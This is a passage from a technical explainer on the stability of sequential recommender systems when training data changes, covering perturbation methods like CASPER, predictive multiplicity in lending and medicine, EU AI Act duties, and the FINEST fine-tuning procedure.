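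LSTM's other scores also fit the hypothesis. All six are between 0.774 and 0.788, so it made almost no difference which interaction Oh and Kumar edited or how. Damage also did not grow in proportion to the number of deletions. When Oh and colleagues deleted 0.1% of Foursquare's training interactions (roughly 170) in 2024, LSTM's RBO was 0.710, a loss of 0.290 from a perfect score of 1. A single deletion caused about three quarters as much loss. The comparison is rough because the 2024 models could train for twice as many epochs.

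Betello and colleagues tested much larger edits and kept the seed fixed. They removed ten check-ins from every user in Foursquare New York, almost 5% of the data, and trained GRU4Rec on the rest. FRBO was 0.105 when the check-ins came from the beginning of each history and 0.110 when they came from the middle. Changing only the seed had also given 0.110.

The most detailed evidence on small disturbances comes from a neighbouring field. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) studied models that fill gaps in databases of facts. To predict which diseases a drug treats, for example, such a model ranks all possible answers, much as a recommender ranks songs. The researchers varied the starting weights, the order of the training data, the random wrong answers used in training and the dropout, one at a time. Each change alone made the top-ten lists about as different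 as changing all four together. Training on a different graphics card with the same seeds had a similar effect. This suggests that deleting a row of training data could also change the lists that much, although the researchers did not delete any.

Other results show that the content of an edit can matter. LatentCross's RBO was 0.961 when Oh and Kumar deleted a user's last interaction and 0.856 when they deleted a user's first. If deletion only had the effect of a new seed, the position would not matter so much. For SASRec on MovieLens 1M, a new seed gave an FRBO of 0.549. Removing ten ratings per user lowered it to about 0.39 when the ratings came from the beginning or middle of the user's history, and to 0.08 when they were the last ten. Large edits therefore do more than reseed that model, but these results don't show what a single deletion does.

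An engineer could settle the question for a given model with four further training runs, each compared with the original one:

1. Use identical data and a new seed. This gives the reseeding level.
2. Use identical data and the same seed, but swap two rows between batches.
3. Delete one interaction in the usual way.
4. Delete the same interaction but keep everything else aligned. Its training case stays in place with a weight of zero in the loss, and a blank replaces the item in later histories.

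If runs 2 and 3 both change the lists about as much as reseeding does, the deletion acts like a new seed. If run 4 gives much more stable lists than run 3, most of the instability comes from shifted rows and random numbers. Each run needs several repetitions.

Qiu, Xu and Wang (2026) used zero weights for a related purpose in *From Benchmarks to the Bench*, which compares several training goals for a model that matches drugs with proteins. To keep the comparison fair, they fed every version of the model the same inputs in the same order and gave zero weight to any that a version didn't need.

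If a deletion changes the lists no more than a new random seed does, removing accidental taps from the log won't make the lists more stable from one retraining to the next. The operator would need to make training itself less sensitive. If deletions change the lists more than a new seed does, it is also worth finding out which interactions have the most influence.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

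Marx, Calmon and Ustun described the general problem in 2020 in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. They found that models making yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person will reoffend, can have nearly the same accuracy and still disagree about individuals. They called this predictive multiplicity. One of their measures, ambiguity, is the share of people whose prediction would be reversed by at least one other model with nearly the same accuracy.

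For rankings, *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) describes a related measure called top-*k* ambiguity, which measures whether any of the equally good models would put a person among the top *k*. Applied to recommendations, it would count the songs that at least one such model would put in Ben's top ten. If there were only 12, his list would be mostly the same whichever model was used, but if there were 80, the ten he sees would depend largely on which model training happened to produce.

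Méroué and colleagues measured which items appear in every model's list. They trained the RotatE model five times on facts from the Freebase database. Its mean reciprocal rank, a measure of accuracy, was 0.288 with a standard deviation of 0.001, yet two runs shared only 4.3 of their top ten answers on average. For nearly a quarter of the questions, no answer was in the top ten of all five runs. Only 54 of 40,932 questions had the same ten answers every time. The TransE model kept nearly eight of its top ten between runs. The choice of model affected stability more than the source of randomness did.

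Similarly accurate models do not always disagree severely. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found that many such models agreed about individual prisoners far more often than they would in the worst case. Rankings may be more vulnerable to disagreement, because a recommender orders thousands of items, many with similar scores, while a risk model usually chooses between a few categories.

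Better accuracy may make recommendations more stable, up to a point. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, found that models disagreed less when making them larger also made them more accurate. Méroué and colleagues found that their least accurate settings were usually the least stable, but the most accurate were not consistently more stable than those with middling accuracy. An engineer therefore can't assume that the more accurate of two good recommenders is also the more stable.

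Researchers who study multiplicity also separate disagreement caused by changes in the data from disagreement caused by seeds and settings. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that a search for conflicting models has to vary the data as well as the seeds and settings. This is a reason not to use the reseeding level in place of a test with real edits.

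*We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) notes that most recommender studies report a single training run with no estimate of the variance, although the seed can meaningfully alter the results. *Beyond Semantic IDs* (2026) instead reports seven runs for each model on MovieLens 1M. One of the models, TIGER, generates a code for the next item instead of scoring the whole catalogue. Its Recall@10 was between 0.2992 and 0.3045 in six runs and 0.2841 in the seventh. A team that trained it only once could have gotten the seventh result and underestimated the model by about 5%. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show how many recommended films the seven runs had in common.

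Two different lists can be equally useful on average. Qiu and colleagues trained their drug model with three random seeds and got similar accuracy each time, but for a given protein, two versions shared only 2.2 of their ten suggested molecules. They also checked some of the suggestions against published laboratory measurements. The number of active molecules among a protein's top five differed between seeds by 0.3 on average, but no seed was clearly better overall.

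## Testing against the most disruptive changes

Random deletions show how an ordinary accident affects people's recommendations, but they rarely include the most damaging interaction. If one interaction in a thousand is unusually disruptive, ten random deletions have about a 1% chance of including one. A developer would need nearly 3,000 deletions for a 95% chance.

Testing the deletion of each interaction would take far too long, because each deletion needs its own training run. Foursquare has about 173,000 training interactions. At an hour and a half per run, the average for Betello and colleagues' models, testing them all would take one graphics card 30 years. Even a small sample requires many runs when a developer repeats it with several seeds. One experiment in *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, took 2,550 training runs to measure the effect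 of removing 50 text sequences under 50 seeds.

### Following a change through the log

CASPER, which Oh and colleagues introduced in 2022, picks out a few interactions worth testing. It does this without retraining the model or using its parameters or gradients. It needs the whole training log, so it suits a system's own developers, who can also delete any record in the log.

CASPER turns the log into a graph in which every interaction is a node. Each node links to the same user's next interaction and to the next interaction anyone has with the same item. An interaction's score is the number of nodes reachable from it through these links, including itself. The idea is that changing one of Ana's plays affects what the model learns from her next play and from anyone's next play of that song, and the effect then spreads from both.

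Here is a log of eight plays in time order:

| Play | Listener | Song | Listener's next play | Song's next play | Plays reached | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cleo | D | 6 | none | 1, 6, 8 | 3 |
| 2 | Ana | A | 4 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 7 |
| 3 | Ben | A | 5 | none | 3, 5, 7, 8 | 4 |
| 4 | Ana | B | 7 | 6 | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 4 |
| 5 | Ben | C | 8 | 7 | 5, 7, 8 | 3 |
| 6 | Cleo | B | none | 8 | 6, 8 | 2 |
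| 7 | Ana | C | none | none | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | Ben | B | none | none | 8 | 1 |

CASPER would choose play 2, with a score of 7, while a random choice would average 3.1. Play 1 is older but scores only 3, because nobody else plays song D and Cleo returns only once. A play always scores higher than the plays it links to, so CASPER only has to score plays with no incoming links, which are plays 1 and 2 here. This helps keep CASPER fast. Its running time grew almost in proportion to the size of the log, up to a million interactions.

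The score counts links and ignores their strength, so it is only a guess at how disruptive a change will be. The developer still has to retrain the model to find out.

Adding up individual scores can also overstate the effect of changing several interactions at once. Plays 3 and 4 score 4 each, but together they reach six plays rather than eight, because both lead to plays 7 and 8. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) describes the general problem that methods which score training examples one by one and take the top few can miss the most influential group. CASPER chooses groups by taking the top scorers. When Oh and colleagues raised the number of deletions from one to eight, the disruption to LatentCross grew roughly in proportion, but a better-chosen group might have disrupted it more.

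### How much worse is a targeted deletion?

Oh and colleagues compared CASPER with other ways of choosing one interaction to delete. TracIn picks the interaction that reduced the model's loss most during training. Rev.Adv. designs a harmful fake user, and for this test they deleted the first interaction of the real user who most resembled it. The table shows the RBO between the old and new lists on Foursquare.

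| Deleted interaction | LSTM | TiSASRec | JODIE | LatentCross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.780 | 0.912 | 0.832 | 0.934 |
| TracIn | 0.773 | 0.855 | 0.871 | 0.963 |
| Rev.Adv. | 0.779 | 0.891 | 0.719 | 0.740 |
| CASPER | 0.771 | 0.845 | 0.790 | 0.666 |

LatentCross was the most stable of the four models after a random deletion and the least stable after CASPER's deletion. On a scale where 0% means shuffled and 100% means identical, the similarity of its lists was 87% after the random deletion and 33% after CASPER's, assuming that two shuffled lists score 0.5, as they probably do here. A developer who tested only random deletions would have picked the model with the worst result in the table.

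For LSTM, the choice of interaction again hardly mattered. CASPER's score was the lowest of the seven methods that Oh and colleagues tried, but the highest was only 0.788. Each score is an average of three runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

CASPER also doesn't always find the most disruptive change, since Rev.Adv. disrupted JODIE's recommendations more. TracIn's choice disrupted LatentCross less than a random deletion did, so an interaction can strongly affect the training loss without much affecting the recommendation lists.

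Replacing an item could be even more disruptive. Oh and colleagues used CASPER to choose an interaction and replaced its item with the least popular one. RBO fell to 0.519 for LatentCross and 0.523 for JODIE, close to the score for shuffled lists. The researchers suggest that an unpopular item changes the model's representation of the user most.

In 2024, Oh and colleagues deleted 0.1% of interactions instead of one, either at random or in order of CASPER's scores. The results for top-10 Jaccard, before any stabilising, were mixed:

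| Model | LastFM, random | LastFM, CASPER | Foursquare, random | Foursquare, CASPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiSASRec | 0.275 | 0.200 | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.354 | 0.357 |
| LSTM | 0.269 | 0.172 | 0.168 | 0.114 |

CASPER was no more disruptive than chance in three of the six comparisons, including both comparisons on BERT4Rec. One possible reason is that BERT4Rec also learns from later items, while CASPER's links run only forward in time.

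### Length limits and training order

Oh and colleagues attribute CASPER's weaker results on LSTM and TiSASRec to these models' limit of 50 past interactions per user. JODIE and LatentCross had no such limit.

Suppose a user has 100 interactions. Without a limit on history length, the first interaction is part of the history for all 99 predictions in training. If the model uses at most the previous 50 interactions, the first one is part of the history for only 50 predictions. Some programs discard all but each user's latest 50 interactions before training. Deleting an older interaction then leaves the training data unchanged, so the recommendation lists come out identical regardless of how stable the model is. A developer should check for this before trusting a perfect score.

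For models with a limit, CASPER builds its graph from only the latest 50 interactions of each user. On LastFM, where listeners average almost 1,200 training plays, this leaves out about 96% of the log.

CASPER also assumes that training goes through the log in time order, so that an early interaction falls in an early mini-batch and can affect all the later ones. Many programs shuffle the training cases instead, so a user's first interaction may be in the last batch. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that CASPER may be worse at choosing which interaction to change for models trained this way.

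Batch order alone is unlikely to explain much, though. Over 50 epochs of training, a change in the first batch has only about one more epoch to spread than a change in the last batch. The number of later predictions that use the interaction probably matters more.

Early training steps don't always have the most influence, either. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each batch of text affected the final loss of Pythia-410M, a small language model. Influence was high very briefly at the start, then low for a long stretch, and rose again towards the end. A recommender goes through its data many times, so its pattern may be different.

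### Do early or late interactions matter more?

Oh and colleagues conclude that changes to early interactions are the most disruptive. Their best evidence comes from tests of LatentCross on Foursquare, each repeated ten times. Inserting an item at the start of a user's history gave an RBO of 0.740, compared with 0.935 at a random place and 0.964 at the end. Deletions and replacements were also most disruptive at the start and least disruptive at the end. However, TiSASRec was less stable after edits to a user's last interaction than after edits to the first, and position hardly mattered for LSTM.

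Betello and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after removing ten interactions from every user. The table shows the change in NDCG (a rank-weighted accuracy score) and the similarity between the top 20 recommendations before and after the removal. The last row shows the difference between two random seeds on unchanged data.

| Removed from every user | SASRec, MovieLens 1M: NDCG | FRBO | GRU4Rec, Foursquare New York: NDCG | FRBO |
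|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten | −0.07% | 0.399 | −0.94% | 0.105 |
| Middle ten | −0.73% | 0.385 | −0.44% | 0.110 |
| Last ten | −56.0% | 0.080 | −7.39% | 0.089 |
| Nothing (new seed) | 0.5% | 0.549 | 0.1% | 0.110 |

The two experiments differ in whose data changed. Oh and colleagues measured how far a change spreads to other people. They edited one interaction, so almost all the users they tested had their full histories. In Betello and colleagues' experiment, every tested user had lost ten interactions. The model had to predict each user's latest choice, and the ten lost interactions, which came shortly before it, were probably the best evidence for predicting it.

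Betello and colleagues don't explicitly say whether they restored the ten missing items to the model's input for testing. If they didn't, part of the 56% loss comes from poorer input rather than changed parameters. That part could be large. In *Towards More Robust and Accurate Sequential Recommendation with Cascade-guided Adversarial Training*, Tan, Heinecke and colleagues (2023) left a trained model unchanged and swapped one item in each user's history for a similar item, chosen to do the most harm. On a dataset of Amazon video reviews, NDCG fell by 23.6% when they swapped the last item and by less than 3% when they swapped the first or a middle one.

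MovieLens may also exaggerate the importance of late items. Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, studied 4.2 million ratings from 2015 to 2018. New users first rated 15 films from a small pool of mostly well-known titles, and the site's recommender then suggested more based on those ratings. Almost half of the users entered all their ratings in a single day. The order of the ratings therefore partly reflects how the site worked, and a sequential model can learn that pattern. Shuffling the order of the training ratings cut SASRec's top-ten hit rate by 42%. Removing each user's last 15 training ratings generally hurt accuracy more than removing the first 15, especially for models that use the order. MovieLens 1M comes from an older version of the site, so this explanation may only partly apply to it.

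The Foursquare results provide little evidence about the effect of a check-in's position, because removing the first ten check-ins changed GRU4Rec's lists hardly more than a new seed did. Removing the last ten lowered the similarity score, FRBO, only to 0.089, although NDCG fell by 7%. A new seed already replaces most of GRU4Rec's top 20, so FRBO has little room to fall further.

Both groups could be right if, as Tan and colleagues argue, early interactions influence more of the training while a user's own predictions depend mostly on the latest ones. A developer could test this by removing the same number of either early or late interactions from half the users, retraining the model, and measuring the two halves separately. If Tan and colleagues are right, removing late interactions should do more damage to recommendations for the users who lost data, and removing early ones should do more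 damage to everyone else's.

### Choosing the changes to test

The test should include changes that the service expects. Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) describe several in *ERASE*, a benchmark for removing data from trained recommenders. Deletion requests are usually small and arrive over time, and many target related records. For instance, a user with an addiction may want a shop to delete their alcohol purchases, or a security team may remove a spammer's clicks. Random deletions across the log resemble neither case. A developer can instead run one test that deletes all the records users and staff asked to remove last month.

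For studying attacks, adding accounts is more realistic than deleting them. Betello (2024), in *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems*, added fake users equal to between 1% and 20% of the real ones. Accuracy for real users stayed fairly steady, but SASRec's lists changed a lot, with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.35 on MovieLens 1M and close to 0 on Foursquare Tokyo. The paper doesn't report how much the lists change when only the random seed changes. In the earlier study by Betello and colleagues, which used different training settings, changing the seed gave similarities of 0.569 on MovieLens 1M and 0.267 on Foursquare Tokyo, so the fake users probably changed the lists more than a new seed alone would have.

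A reasonable plan for each seed might be:

| Change to the training data | Training runs |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1% of interactions deleted at random | 3 |
| The same number deleted from the start of users' histories | 2 |
| The same number deleted from the end | 2 |
| CASPER's top choices, one at a time | 2 |
| Last month's real deletions | 1 |
| Fake accounts | 1 |

Testing with three seeds takes 36 runs, or 54 hours at an hour and a half per run. Comparing the three models trained on unchanged data gives the reseeding level without extra runs. Large services will have to test less, because the companies that Lubitzsch and colleagues interviewed need up to a day to retrain a model.

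Candidates can also come from methods other than CASPER. *MAGIC* (2025) presents a way to predict how a particular trained model would have differed without certain training data, if all random choices had stayed the same. This method could be a useful alternative for models that train on shuffled data, where CASPER's assumptions are weakest.

Any interaction whose deletion seems highly disruptive needs a second test with new seeds. *f-INE* (2025) shows that estimates of a training example's influence can differ between seeds, and *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) finds that noise often dominates these estimates. If a developer tries 20 deletions with one seed and keeps the worst, that result is partly due to chance. It also helps to remove examples the way *LoRIF* does, leaving the removed example's batch one short and every other example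 in its original place.

The lowest similarity from all these tests is only the worst case found so far. As the JODIE results show, another search method may find a worse one.

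## Where unstable recommendations do harm: healthcare, housing and finance

A reshuffled playlist does a listener little harm, but in 2022 Oh and colleagues warned that the same instability could be disruptive or even dangerous in healthcare, finance, education and housing. In 2024, Oh and colleagues again named healthcare, housing and finance. Neither paper tests these uses. The experiments cover songs, check-ins, Wikipedia edits and Reddit posts, and they measure how much the lists change, not whether anyone is worse off.

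An unstable list harms Ben only if retraining moves a better option below one that is worse for him, and he or his adviser follows the list. The closest evidence on these steps comes from studies of how much one person's predicted medical risk or creditworthiness depends on the particular data used to train the model.

### A treatment suggestion and another patient's record

Oh and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests treatments based on electronic health records. Errors get into these records when staff digitise handwritten notes or transcribe voice memos. Suppose transcription software records the wrong drug name for Cleo. When the hospital retrains the system, the error shifts the parameters that all patients share, and the drug at the top of Ben's list drops to third. His doctor, short of time, prescribes the new first choice. Ben's own record is correct, so checking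 it would not reveal the problem.

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, measured how much medical predictions depend on the training data. They used the records of 40,830 heart-attack patients, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days, and trained a model that used seven facts about each patient, such as age and low blood pressure, to predict the risk of death. They then trained new models on many samples of the same size, drawn with replacement from the same patients, so each sample included some patients several times and left out about 37% of them. They compared the models' predictions for the same patient, and also tried this with smaller groups of patients.

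| Patients (deaths) | Model | Average shift in a patient's risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,830 (2,851) | Logistic regression | 0.27 percentage points | No patient averaged more than about 2 points |
| 752 (53) | Regression that shrinks weak predictors | 1.9 points | A risk of 40% ranged from about 20% to 60% |
| 752 (53) | Random forest, default settings | 4.7 points | A risk of 10% ranged from 0% to 50% |
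| 300 (21) | Logistic regression | 3 points | A risk of 50% ranged from 10% to 80% |

Stability depended on the model's settings as well as the amount of data. When Riley and Collins limited the size of the trees in the random forest, its average shift fell from 4.7 points to 1.9.

However, these tests change far more than one record. Redrawing a sample of *N* patients is like making about *N* small random edits at once. Their effects partly cancel out, so the total is roughly √*N* times the effect of a typical single edit. A typical edit therefore changes the risk by roughly 0.27/√40,830, or about 0.001 percentage points, with the full dataset, and by roughly 3/√300, or less than 0.2 points, with 300 patients. One error in Cleo's record would hardly change Ben's risk under either logistic regression, unless her record was very unusual.

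This estimate works for logistic regression because its training normally has a single best solution, which every run reaches. A neural network can settle on many different solutions, and its training can amplify a small edit to the data. Ben's case is therefore plausible if the hospital uses a neural recommender and far-fetched if it uses a simple regression trained on many patients. But many medical models are trained on little data. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* reports that thousands of new clinical models are developed each year and that most are not reliable enough for clinical use. It recommends larger training datasets.

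Doctors often act on a cut-off, for example by ordering a scan if a patient's risk is above 2%. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, trained five kinds of model on 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. Three of the models were equally good at ranking patients with a clot above those without one, but they gave one patient risks of 2.8%, 1.2% and 1.1%, on different sides of the study's 2% cut-off. One of the three, a ridge regression, put every patient above the cut-off, while ordinary logistic regression put about a quarter below it.

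This result is limited evidence about ranked lists. Two models can disagree about which patients are above 2% and still put them in almost the same order, so a recommender that shows only the order would give nearly the same list with either model. Yusufujiang and colleagues also compared different kinds of model, whereas a hospital that retrains its system usually keeps the same kind and changes the data.

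### A flat that drops out of view

Suppose Ana is looking for a flat on a site that shows ten listings at a time. The site retrains its recommender overnight, and a flat she would have liked drops from eighth place to fourteenth. She never scrolls that far, and someone else rents it. A song that drops out of her top ten will still be there next month, but a flat may be gone in days. The landlord can also lose out if the people most likely to want the flat no longer see it.

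The stability papers include no housing data. Their closest dataset is Foursquare, where users also choose among places. After Oh and colleagues deleted 0.1% of the Foursquare interactions, TiSASRec kept on average only 27% to 43% of the places in a user's top ten. If a property site's model were equally unstable, a similar deletion would change most of the ten flats it recommends to Ana.

Unstable recommendations would not necessarily reduce a person's chance of finding the right flat. Suppose 40% of equally accurate models would put a particular flat in her top ten. If she visits the site once, her chance of seeing it is 40% whether the site's model is stable or not. If she visits on five days and the site keeps one stable model, she has a 40% chance of seeing the flat every time and a 60% chance of never seeing it. If the site retrained its model every night and each result were independent,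 her chance of seeing the flat at least once would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Real retrainings share most of their data, so the gain would be smaller.

*Allocation Multiplicity* cites work by Jain and colleagues on the need for deliberate randomness when there isn't enough of something for everyone. An unstable recommender is a poor substitute for a lottery, though, because nobody has set or checked the odds. Instability can also make it hard for someone to find a flat they saw yesterday, but a saved-listings page would solve that without changing the model.

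### A loan that depends on a stranger

Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, imagine someone in reasonable financial health whose car loan depends on whether a stranger once applied to the same bank. They tested whether neural networks behave this way by training them on data that differed by one person, keeping everything else the same, including the starting weights and the calculations on the graphics card. In one task, the networks predicted from American census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, as a stand-in for creditworthiness.

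In one case, the network predicted with 0.87 confidence that a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a degree earned more than $50,000. When Black and Fredrikson removed a 39-year-old male service worker from the training data, the new network predicted that she did not. The two people had no obvious connection. Removing him changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset.

In 100 repeats of the test, each removing a different person from the training data, about 10% of the people in the census data got a different prediction at least once, as did about 7% in a German dataset on creditworthiness. Every removal changed the prediction for at least one other person. Linear models were much more stable on these two datasets, and the predictions that did change were low-confidence ones.

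Changing the random seed affected roughly as many people as removing one person's record did. Changing the seed had a larger effect than removal on the German data and a smaller one on the census data. These results fit the idea that deleting one record can act much like a new seed.

This is the closest match to the claim about recommenders because it isolates how one person's data affects other people. Ranked lists should change even more often, since many items have nearly equal scores, but each change is usually milder. A loan offer that drops from third to fourth place on a comparison site is still available, whereas an applicant the bank rejects gets no loan.

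Lenders may also find rejections harder to defend. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes an applicant whom one model rejects but an equally accurate model would approve, and calls the general problem a "crisis of justifiability".

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, redrew the whole training set, as Riley and Collins did, and trained 101 random forests for each dataset. They measured self-consistency, the chance that two of the models make the same prediction about a person. An even split between the models gives about 0.5, and a split of 82% to 18% gives about 0.7. In COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend, about half the people scored below 0.7, and nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5, which made their predictions practically a coin toss. In a census dataset on income, most people scored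 above 0.9.

A lender can't tell from these results where its own model would fall. Cooper and colleagues also released a toolkit for US mortgage records, which makes it easier to run the same kind of test on mortgage decisions. That test would not show whether a website lists mortgage offers in a stable order.

### When an expert makes the decision

A doctor or loan officer may ignore a score that seems wrong. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, using 19,545 applications at a selective American university. They trained two models on slightly different historical data to predict each applicant's chance of admission. The models were about equally accurate but gave more than 70% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each application, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

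Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when admissions officers saw the higher of the two scores, even when the scores were far apart. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and background information, and the university didn't use the score as a cut-off.

This is reassuring for Ben if his doctor examines him and considers all the reasonable treatments. It is less reassuring for Ana, because the university gave its officers every applicant's file along with the score, whereas a recommender also affects which options people look at. Ana can't judge a flat she never sees, and a doctor who considers only the first three suggestions has the same problem.

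Experts sometimes act on scores. Lee and colleagues describe Stevenson and Doleac's study of judges in Virginia, in which higher risk scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. The judges still used discretion, for instance by being lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. A hospital or bank would need to test how its own staff respond to scores.

### Who gets the least stable lists

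In 2022, Oh and colleagues grouped users by how accurately LatentCross predicted their choices. On both Foursquare and LastFM, the fifth of users with the lowest MRR had the least stable top-ten lists after CASPER's deletion. On Foursquare, this group's lists were also the least stable under every other method of choosing the deletion. The researchers conclude that low-accuracy users are affected more by any perturbation method, but they compared the methods only for LatentCross on Foursquare. Their later result for BERT4Rec on LastFM makes the pattern more convincing.

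This may be because the model has little useful evidence about these users, which would leave many items nearly tied, but neither paper tests this explanation. If a treatment recommender behaved the same way, patients with unusual combinations of illnesses might get suggestions that are both the least accurate and the least stable.

In 2024, Oh and colleagues cited the 2022 study for the claim that instability may affect some demographic groups more than others. But that study grouped users only by how accurate their recommendations were, not by age, sex, income or ethnicity, so it isn't evidence for that claim.

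Evidence is mixed on whether prediction models are less stable for some groups than others. In a model that Riley and Collins trained on 752 patients, the average shift in predicted risk was 2.7 percentage points for women and 1.7 for men. They consider the difference small and suggest it may come from women's slightly higher predicted risks, since high predicted risks tend to be less stable. Cooper and colleagues found less consistent predictions for men in the census data and practically no difference between racial groups in COMPAS. Operators therefore have to measure stability for each group, because they can't assume which will have the least stable results.

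### Is an arbitrary recommendation unfair?

Black and Fredrikson argue that a decision can be unfair because it is arbitrary, even if it doesn't disadvantage any particular group. If a bank rejects someone because a stranger's record is missing from its data, it can't give a reason that relates to the applicant. They therefore measure whether a prediction is consistent, not whether it is correct. They accept that arbitrary predictions may be fine when little is at stake or when nobody needs a consistent justification, which would excuse an unstable playlist but not an unstable loan decision.

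The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman take a narrower view in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They argue that an arbitrary decision is not a moral problem in itself except in special circumstances. It becomes one when many organisations use the same algorithm, or algorithms built on the same data, because the same person may then lose out everywhere. On this view, it matters little if one property site hides a flat from Ana while others show it, but much more if every site uses the same model. Making that model more stable would not help her, because it would keep hiding the same flats.

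Another reply is that a change between equally good options harms nobody. If two drugs would work equally well for Ben, he loses nothing when the system recommends one instead of the other. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) accepts that disagreement between equally accurate models can do harm in medical or legal decisions but describes it as "not inherently bad". Riley and Collins point out that a medical model can benefit patients as a whole even if its predictions for individuals are unstable.

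This reply works only if the options are equally good for the user. A recommender's scores usually estimate how likely a user is to choose each item, not how good the item is for them. Suppose two funds hold the same shares, but one charges 0.2% a year and the other 1.2%. Savers who ignore fees may choose the two funds equally often, so a recommender could give them nearly equal scores. If the shares grow by 5% a year before fees, £10,000 becomes about £25,500 after 20 years in the cheaper fund and £21,100 in the other. A swap at the top of the list could therefore cost a saver £4,400, while hardly changing the recommender's accuracy.

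An operator can check whether instability is harmful by looking at the items that trade places after retraining. Doctors could judge whether the swapped treatments are equally suitable, and a fund platform could compare fees and risks. If most swaps are between equivalent options, the instability is mostly harmless. If they aren't, the operator should also ask whether the model is predicting the right thing, since a stable list could still put the expensive fund first every time.

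Oh and colleagues suggest that if unrelated edits can easily change a user's recommendations, perhaps nobody should follow them. That goes too far when several options are good, because a doctor choosing between two equally effective drugs still has to prescribe one. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) make the more limited suggestion that people could choose not to rely on a risk estimate when competing models give a patient conflicting risks. For a list of treatments, the equivalent might be to present the leading options as a group without ranking them.

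A stable recommendation can still be arbitrary. If ten equally accurate models would give Ben ten different lists, a service that picks one model and keeps using it has still chosen his list by chance. His list won't change without explanation, but he could be stuck with one of the worse ones.

### Legal duties in the European Union

Under European data protection law, as Black and Fredrikson describe it, lenders that use automated systems must give applicants "meaningful information about the logic involved", and applicants can contest a decision and ask for a human review. Some legal scholars think the explanation must trace the decision to details of the person's own application. A lender would struggle to do that if the outcome depended on someone else's record. Riley and Collins add that when a model's predictions are unstable, the usual methods of explaining them give unstable explanations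 too.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring stability. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifetime. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and, where appropriate, have protections against manipulated training data. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

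| Use | High-risk under the Act? | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Yes, except for detecting fraud | December 2, 2027 |
| Deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits, such as housing assistance | Yes, if done by or for a public authority | December 2, 2027 |
| Suggesting treatments | Generally yes, if the software is a medical device that needs outside approval | August 2, 2028 |
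| Ordering rental listings, mortgage offers or funds for people to browse | Not on the Act's list | No date |

Article 15 therefore covers the loan decision in Black and Fredrikson's example and probably Ben's treatment list, but not Ana's search for a flat. It doesn't set a minimum similarity between the results of two training runs. A lender could show that its retrained model is as accurate as the old one even though many applicants would now get a different answer. Whether that counts as performing consistently is open to interpretation.

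## Fine-tuning a recommender to keep its rankings, step by step

The standard training loss does little to fix the order of items other than the user's true next choice, so FINEST adds that order to the training goal. Oh and colleagues designed it as a form of fine-tuning: it takes a recommender that already works, called the base model, and trains it further from its current parameters. With the settings from their experiments, the procedure is:

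1. Run the base model on every training case and save the top 200 items of each rank list, in order. These are the reference lists.
2. Copy the training data and change a random 1% of the interactions in the copy.
3. Compute the usual next-item loss on the changed copy.
4. Compare the model's current scores with the reference lists and add a penalty for items that are out of order. Leave out the cases that step 2 changed.
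5. Update the parameters to reduce the loss and the penalty together.
6. Discard the changed copy and go back to step 2, for 50 epochs in all.

The fine-tuned recommender is the same kind and size as the base model, and the service runs it in the same way. FINEST needs only the model's scores and the ability to keep training it, so it should work with any sequential recommender.

### Where the reference lists come from

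The log records which song Ben played next but not which songs should have been second to tenth on his list, so there is no correct order to train towards. Oh and colleagues use the base model's own order instead. FINEST therefore preserves the base model's poor suggestions along with its good ones, and they say the base model's accuracy should be comparable to the state of the art.

Saving only the top 200 films for each training case keeps the reference lists small enough to store easily. MovieLens-10M, a set of 10 million film ratings, has about 9 million training cases, so at two bytes per film the lists take up about 3.6 gigabytes. Complete lists of all 10,000 films would take up 180 gigabytes.

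FINEST protects every list equally, including new users' lists. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always desirable. If Cleo has played only two songs, each is important evidence about her taste, and her list should change when one of them does. An operator could exclude cases with very short histories from the penalty.

The operator also has to decide which model supplies the reference lists after the log changes. Suppose the service deletes Ana's accidental tap and wants Ben's list to stay the same. If it retrains a base model from scratch on the edited log and saves new reference lists from that model, Ben's songs may already be in a different order, and FINEST will preserve the new order. To keep the old order, the service has to reuse the old model's lists, and preferably its parameters too.

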